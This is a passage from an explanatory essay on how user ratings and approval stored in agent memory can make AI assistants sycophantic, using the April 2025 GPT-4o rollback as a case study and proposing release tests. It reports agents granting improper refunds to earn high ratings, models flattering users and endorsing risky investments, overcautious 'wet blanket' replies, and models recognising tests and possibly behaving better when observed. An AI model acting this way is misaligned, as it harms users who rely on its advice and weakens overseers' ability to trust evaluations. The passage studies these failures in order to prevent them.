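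Across 97 two-week shopping runs, final performance tended to be worse when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (a rank correlation of −0.81). This makes it risky to treat vague gratitude as approval. Meta's training set counted silence as dislike, but the result suggests that a developer should ignore silence instead, though this leaves far less data.

Even when the judge read users' reactions correctly, this was not enough if users couldn't see the result. In a customer-service setting, customers saw the conversation but not the company's records, and 80% of the attempts the judge accepted were failures for which customers had thanked the model. A user who gives a thumbs-up to bad savings advice is in much the same position. The models were tiny and the users simulated, so the speed of these collapses may not carry over to a large assistant.

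### Approval stored in an agent's memory

An assistant can repeat what users liked even if nobody retrains it. Many agents (assistants that use tools to carry out tasks) save records of past work. When a similar request arrives, the software adds the relevant records to the model's instructions. If those records show that users rated an action highly, the model may choose it again, receive another high rating and add another record that favours the action.

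Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent of this kind and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its safety was steady until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. One rating could have this effect because memory has no drift penalty to keep the agent close to its earlier behaviour.

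In a separate test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three successful and three failed experiences in the agent's memory. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed what had succeeded before, even though it went against the interests of users or the business. Without the memories, none of the models tested did so. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

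These tests show that the loop can happen, but their setup made it easy. The customer-service instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and listed how often each action had achieved it. One published prompt for a simulated customer required a high score only if the salesperson lied about the product. There is little evidence from real businesses. Todd, in *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking*, relays a CNBC report of a live agent that kept granting refunds outside company policy after one earned a positive review. The story closely matches the simulation, but a second-hand account can't show how common such cases are.

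In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of biased feedback more directly. They gave nine models memories that mixed sound and misleading entries, then asked three rounds of related questions on subjects such as health and finance. In half of the tests, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers, and the model stored this feedback. On the advice questions, models gave unsafe answers about 76% of the time in the first round, with or without feedback. By the third round, the rate was 86% with biased feedback and 75% without it.

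The misleading memories therefore caused much of the harm before any user reacted, and feedback added about 11 points. The overall effect across advice and tool-use tasks is also smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text reports a rise from 71.6% to 87.8% with feedback, but the first-round average is about 75% when calculated from the results for individual models.

A tool for correcting memories, combined with web search, cut the third-round rate for advice questions with biased feedback from 86% to 50%. On tasks that involved following stored procedures, the correction tool alone cut the rate only from 90% to 82%. Memory can also make agents less safe without biased praise. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that this happened when agents stored experience from harmless tasks alone, and that they did not recover as they continued.

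An assistant can also save users' opinions to memory. Suppose the user with the savings says that only timid people keep cash, and the assistant saves a note that they prefer bold investments. Months later, the note could shape its advice about a mortgage. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this carry-over in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, using 16 models and two agent systems. Later answers relied on a user's questionable claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Some of this difference may be due to which claims the agents saved. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user had.

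Newer models failed less often. GPT-6 Sol's overall failure rate was 15% or less in both systems, compared with 71% and 53% for GPT-5.5. A saved note still more than doubled the failure rate for newer generations. Editing the note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, but on one model it only reduced failures from about 37% to 31%.

*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) studied a similar problem, in which agents that learned from users' appreciation wrongly applied earlier permission to instructions in new outside content. Developers can at least read and delete stored approvals, which is much harder with changes to a model's weights. They could keep ratings out of memory, or store each one with the conditions that justified the action, such as proof that the product was faulty. An agent that later retrieved the record would have a reason to check for proof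 before granting another refund.

### Choosing signals, weights, topics and limits

A reaction is most useful when the person giving it has already seen the result. A programmer who keeps an edit after running it knows more than one who has just received it. Typed replies can also identify what went wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its answer before and after it receives the user's next message, and uses the difference as a training signal. If a user who wanted only "yes" or "no" complains about a full sentence, training can target the extra words. But a user who replies before the share price falls knows no more about the investment than one who gives a thumbs-up.

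No single weight suits every topic. A developer could let hearts influence the tone of a birthday message but give them no weight in conversations about money, health or relationships. Leaving those topics out of training reduces the direct incentive to give bad advice on them. However, Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting sometimes spread to others, so the developer should still test the excluded topics. A company in Meta's position would also lose much of the feedback that hearts provide, because they are concentrated in emotional conversations.

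Before training starts, the developer should limit how far answers can shift in either direction. Cursor caught Composer's avoidance by tracking how often the model edited code. For savings advice, the developer could track how often answers recommend the purchase, mention the emergency fund or end without any recommendation. If any of these measures crosses its limit, training should stop, even if ratings are still rising. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) similarly checks each proposed change to a personal agent's instructions for safety and usefulness before adopting it.

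The pace of training also has to match how long harm takes to appear. A model updated every five hours could go through 144 updates in 30 days. If the developer waits a month to ask users about their savings, all of those updates could have reinforced the same bad advice. Frequent updates make sense for faults that a programmer notices within the hour, but training on financial advice should wait for the follow-up answers.

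## Deciding on release and watching what follows

Before releasing an updated assistant to everyone, a developer usually runs it through prepared tests and gives it to a small group of users in an A/B test. OpenAI did both in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The results looked good, so the company released the update to all users, but it withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic.

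### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. According to OpenAI, the April update combined changes to how it used user feedback, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes involving memory and fresher data. The company believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

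The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, relayed a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had called an absurd business idea genius and recommended putting $30,000 into it. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happened, but the advice closely resembles the risky answer to the savings question.

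OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second account appeared on 2 May and describes the training and the release decision. Willison, who had found the first account thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on an outage. It gives these dates:

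| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and, late that night, changed its system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

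About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a few days of bad advice could have affected many decisions.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI's prepared tests included mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, with some tests on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

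In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talk to each new version before release, which the company calls a "vibe check", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later said this was the wrong call.

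The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language.

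The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. In that case, some staff recognised the fault, but no procedure required anyone to act on what they said.

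OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive, and that it pays attention to whether they return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. But Cheng and colleagues found that people are also more inclined to return to an assistant that takes their side. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

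### Why the A/B test missed the fault

If a developer trains an assistant on immediate ratings and then tests it on immediate ratings, the test has the same bias as the training. In the savings example, one round of training raised the share of risky answers from 20% to 53%. With the earlier invented approval rates, an A/B test of the two versions would look like this:

| | Old version | New version | Change |
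|---|---|---|---|
| Risky answers | 20% | 53% | +33 points |
| Users who approve at once | 63% | 68% | +5 points |
| Users who still approve after a month | 55% | 51% | −4 points |

A test that ends within a few days would record the five-point gain and miss the four-point loss. With more users, the company would measure the gain more precisely and become more confident in the wrong decision.

The gain was almost guaranteed. With only two kinds of answer, each with a fixed approval rate,

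change in approval = change in the share of risky answers × reward gap.

Training moves the share of risky answers in the direction that the gap favours, so the change in share and the gap have the same sign and approval rises. If users had preferred careful answers by 0.15 instead, training would have made risky answers rarer, and approval would still have risen. The A/B test can confirm that training raised the ratings, but not whether the ratings were a good guide to users' interests.

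Asking users again after a month would help only if the developer looked separately at conversations about decisions like the savings question. Suppose these make up one conversation in 100 and nothing else changed. Averaged over all conversations, the loss of four points shrinks to 0.04 points. The developer would need about 12 million follow-up ratings of each version to get a margin of error that small.

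A/B tests can favour risky advice even when no ratings are used in training. If five candidate versions differed only in how often they gave the risky answer, from 10% to 50% of the time, immediate approval would range from 61.5% for the most careful version to 67.5% for the least careful. A company that released the best-liked version would therefore choose the one that gives the most risky advice. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. Even if OpenAI had removed the thumbs reward, it could still have made ChatGPT more sycophantic by choosing updates this way.

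A/B tests can still reveal slow answers, needless refusals and features that nobody wants, and Meta's tests correctly showed that users gave more hearts to the versions trained on hearts. But a developer needs another measure to find out whether the advice got worse.

### How far the thumbs reward was to blame

In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that each may have played a part in making the combined model sycophantic. An example with invented numbers shows how changes can combine in this way. Suppose the primary reward scores the careful answer 0.04 higher than the risky one. Users' ratings score the risky answer 0.15 higher, or 0.20 higher if the assistant remembers users' hopes from earlier conversations and can appeal to them. The developer adds the ratings with a weight of 0.2 and lowers the primary reward's weight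 from 1 to 0.8. Without memory, the careful answer still scores 0.002 higher overall, but with memory, the risky answer scores 0.008 higher.

| Changes in the update | Calculation | Risky answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None, or memory alone | −0.04 | −0.040 |
| Thumbs reward alone | 0.2 × 0.15 − 0.8 × 0.04 | −0.002 |
| Thumbs reward and memory | 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.8 × 0.04 | +0.008 |

Each change would pass if tested separately, because the careful answer would still score higher than the risky one. The changes reward risky advice only when combined. OpenAI found that memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

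Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined the update after the decision to withdraw it and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their finding makes it more likely that the ratings mattered, but it is the company's own diagnosis. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs reward, which would be the most direct test. Completely separating the effects of feedback, memory and fresher data would require training eight models, one for each combination.

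The problem may have begun before April. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the Times, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If GG was already sycophantic, the reward added in April can't explain the whole problem. Ratings may still have contributed to the earlier sycophancy, since OpenAI's first account describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. Selection by A/B test could have had a similar effect.

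Interconnects, a newsletter about training language models, notes that the update changed the model itself, not just its system prompt. It suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the request and judges the answer, much as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. The thumbs reward relies on users judging answers to their own requests, and experiments have shown that biased ratings can make models more agreeable. The reward probably contributed to the April failure, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

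### What OpenAI promised and what has changed

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B results look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing and to users' long-term satisfaction
- improve its prepared tests and A/B tests
- let volunteers try some updates before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

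OpenAI acted on its promise of sycophancy tests within months. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it graded answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, gives average sycophancy scores on prepared requests of 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

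These A/B tests avoided the weakness of the April test because they measured sycophancy directly in a random sample of answers, whether or not users liked those answers. They could still miss forms of sycophancy that the grading overlooked, especially if OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing.

OpenAI then did more work on distress and dependence. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that cut inadequate responses by 65–80%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users hold long conversations involving mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. To pass, every reply has to comply with the safety policy. Astra did better than its predecessor in all three areas. But the card's chapters on model safety, health and alignment have no separate section on sycophancy.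 An assistant could do well in these tests and still encourage a calm, healthy user to put all their savings into one company's shares.

The GPT-6 Astra card also describes alignment tests that a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff can use it widely. The company introduced these tests as part of its precautions against the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI is therefore willing to hold back a model because of its behavior, but this doesn't show that it would hold one back for flattering users.

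OpenAI's current use of ratings is less clear. In an August 2025 post, the company said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, as opposed to whether users liked an answer in the moment. This leaves open whether thumbs ratings still act as a reward for the model that writes the answers. In GPT-5, live user preferences helped train the router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model handles a request. If users preferred quick, confident replies about their savings, the router could learn to send such questions to the fast model. The risk seems modest, because the router also learned from measured correctness and the two models had similar sycophancy scores (0.052 and 0.040).

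OpenAI also uses feedback more safely, to find faults. To test the factual accuracy of GPT-6 Astra, it took conversations in which users had reported errors and checked whether the new model made the same errors.

Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and its recent system cards still cover the subject. Its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 included investigations of sycophancy. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer that measured only sycophancy would have missed the increase in these responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also covers child safety and mental health, with results comparable to those for Opus 5.

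### Testing the version that users will get

A release check needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on users' immediate approval. Before seeing any results, the developer should also decide which result would stop the launch, because a bad score is easy to excuse in a version that users love.

The main test should use requests where the careful answer is likely to be unpopular, such as the savings question from someone who hopes for a yes. The current and new versions answer the same requests, and experts judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. If the current version gives risky answers 20% of the time, about 1,100 independent answers from each version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. The developer should test the complete update with memory switched on, since individually harmless changes can cause harm in combination. It should also count needless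 warnings, so that a version that discourages every plan doesn't pass.

The test requests should resemble real ones, because models sometimes recognise a test and may behave better when they do. OpenAI took about 54,000 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last reply from each conversation and had GPT-6 Astra write a new one. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. A developer could use the same method on past conversations about money, after removing personal details. The method works for only one reply at a time, because the user's next message responded to the old answer. For longer conversations, the developer would need simulated users or volunteers.

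### Results for vulnerable users

The developer also needs separate limits for groups that an average would hide. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 100,000 randomly chosen users would include only about 70 of them. If an update gave harmful encouragement to half of those 70, the roughly 35 people affected would be too few to change the overall result noticeably.

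The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Many things can contribute to a crisis, and these cases are not evidence about the April update in particular. But they do show why a developer should look for such users deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample.

OpenAI now reports separate results for users under 18 in six categories, including emotional reliance and eating disorders, so testing by group is practical. For financial advice, the groups might include people in debt, first-time investors and users whose stored memories show they want encouragement. The developer would have to write new tests for these groups, because public benchmarks missed the targeted harm in experiments by Williams and colleagues. Simulated users can help, but OpenAI warns that its deliberately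 difficult tests don't indicate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

### Giving objections some force

OpenAI's testers could say that the April update felt wrong, but they could not stop it. A written objection could delay a launch until somebody has tested whether the objection is right. This is more workable than giving every tester a permanent veto, which would go too far because experts sometimes dislike changes that users have good reason to want. The Model Behavior team's complaint was specific enough to test. Within a day or two, OpenAI could have counted how often HH and the current version praised weak ideas or prolonged conversations that had reached a natural end.

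If the test supports the objection, the final decision should belong to someone who isn't responsible for increasing usage. A manager with a usage goal would find it hard to reject a version that brought people back every day. OpenAI faced this kind of pressure after releasing GPT-5, when some users complained that the less sycophantic model was colder. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

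### Following users after the launch

Some harm will appear only after release, so the developer should keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a few months. Without this group, it would be hard to tell whether people regret their decisions because the assistant got worse or because share prices fell for everyone. Users in the group will miss some improvements. If the developer finds that either version is causing serious harm, it should move users off that version.

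To detect the four-point loss in the savings example with a margin of error of two points, the developer would need about 4,800 replies per version from people who had asked for that kind of advice. If 37% replied, as in the survey of Character.AI users, the developer would have to contact about 13,000 people per version. A company whose product has hundreds of millions of users could do this, but a small company probably couldn't and would have to rely more on expert judgements.

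The developer can't wait for the follow-up before reacting to an obvious fault. In April 2025, users complained right away because the flattery was blatant. Bad financial advice can sound sensible, so complaints shouldn't be the only trigger for a rollback. The developer could also have graders check a random sample of live answers every day. With 500 answers to savings questions, the margin of error would be about four points, small enough to notice within a day that the share of risky answers had risen from 20% to 30%. The developer would restore the old version if that share passed a limit set before launch.

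The version the developer plans to restore has to pass the same tests, or users may end up with another sycophantic model, as they apparently did with GG. A new system prompt can reduce the harm in the meantime, but OpenAI notes that it has a more limited effect than further training. Restoring an old model also doesn't remove what the faulty one saved to memory or the ratings that users gave it. If those ratings went into the next round of training unchecked, the withdrawn version's best-liked answers could shape its replacement. The developer should also contact users who asked about important decisions while the faulty version was live, because some may not yet have acted on its advice.
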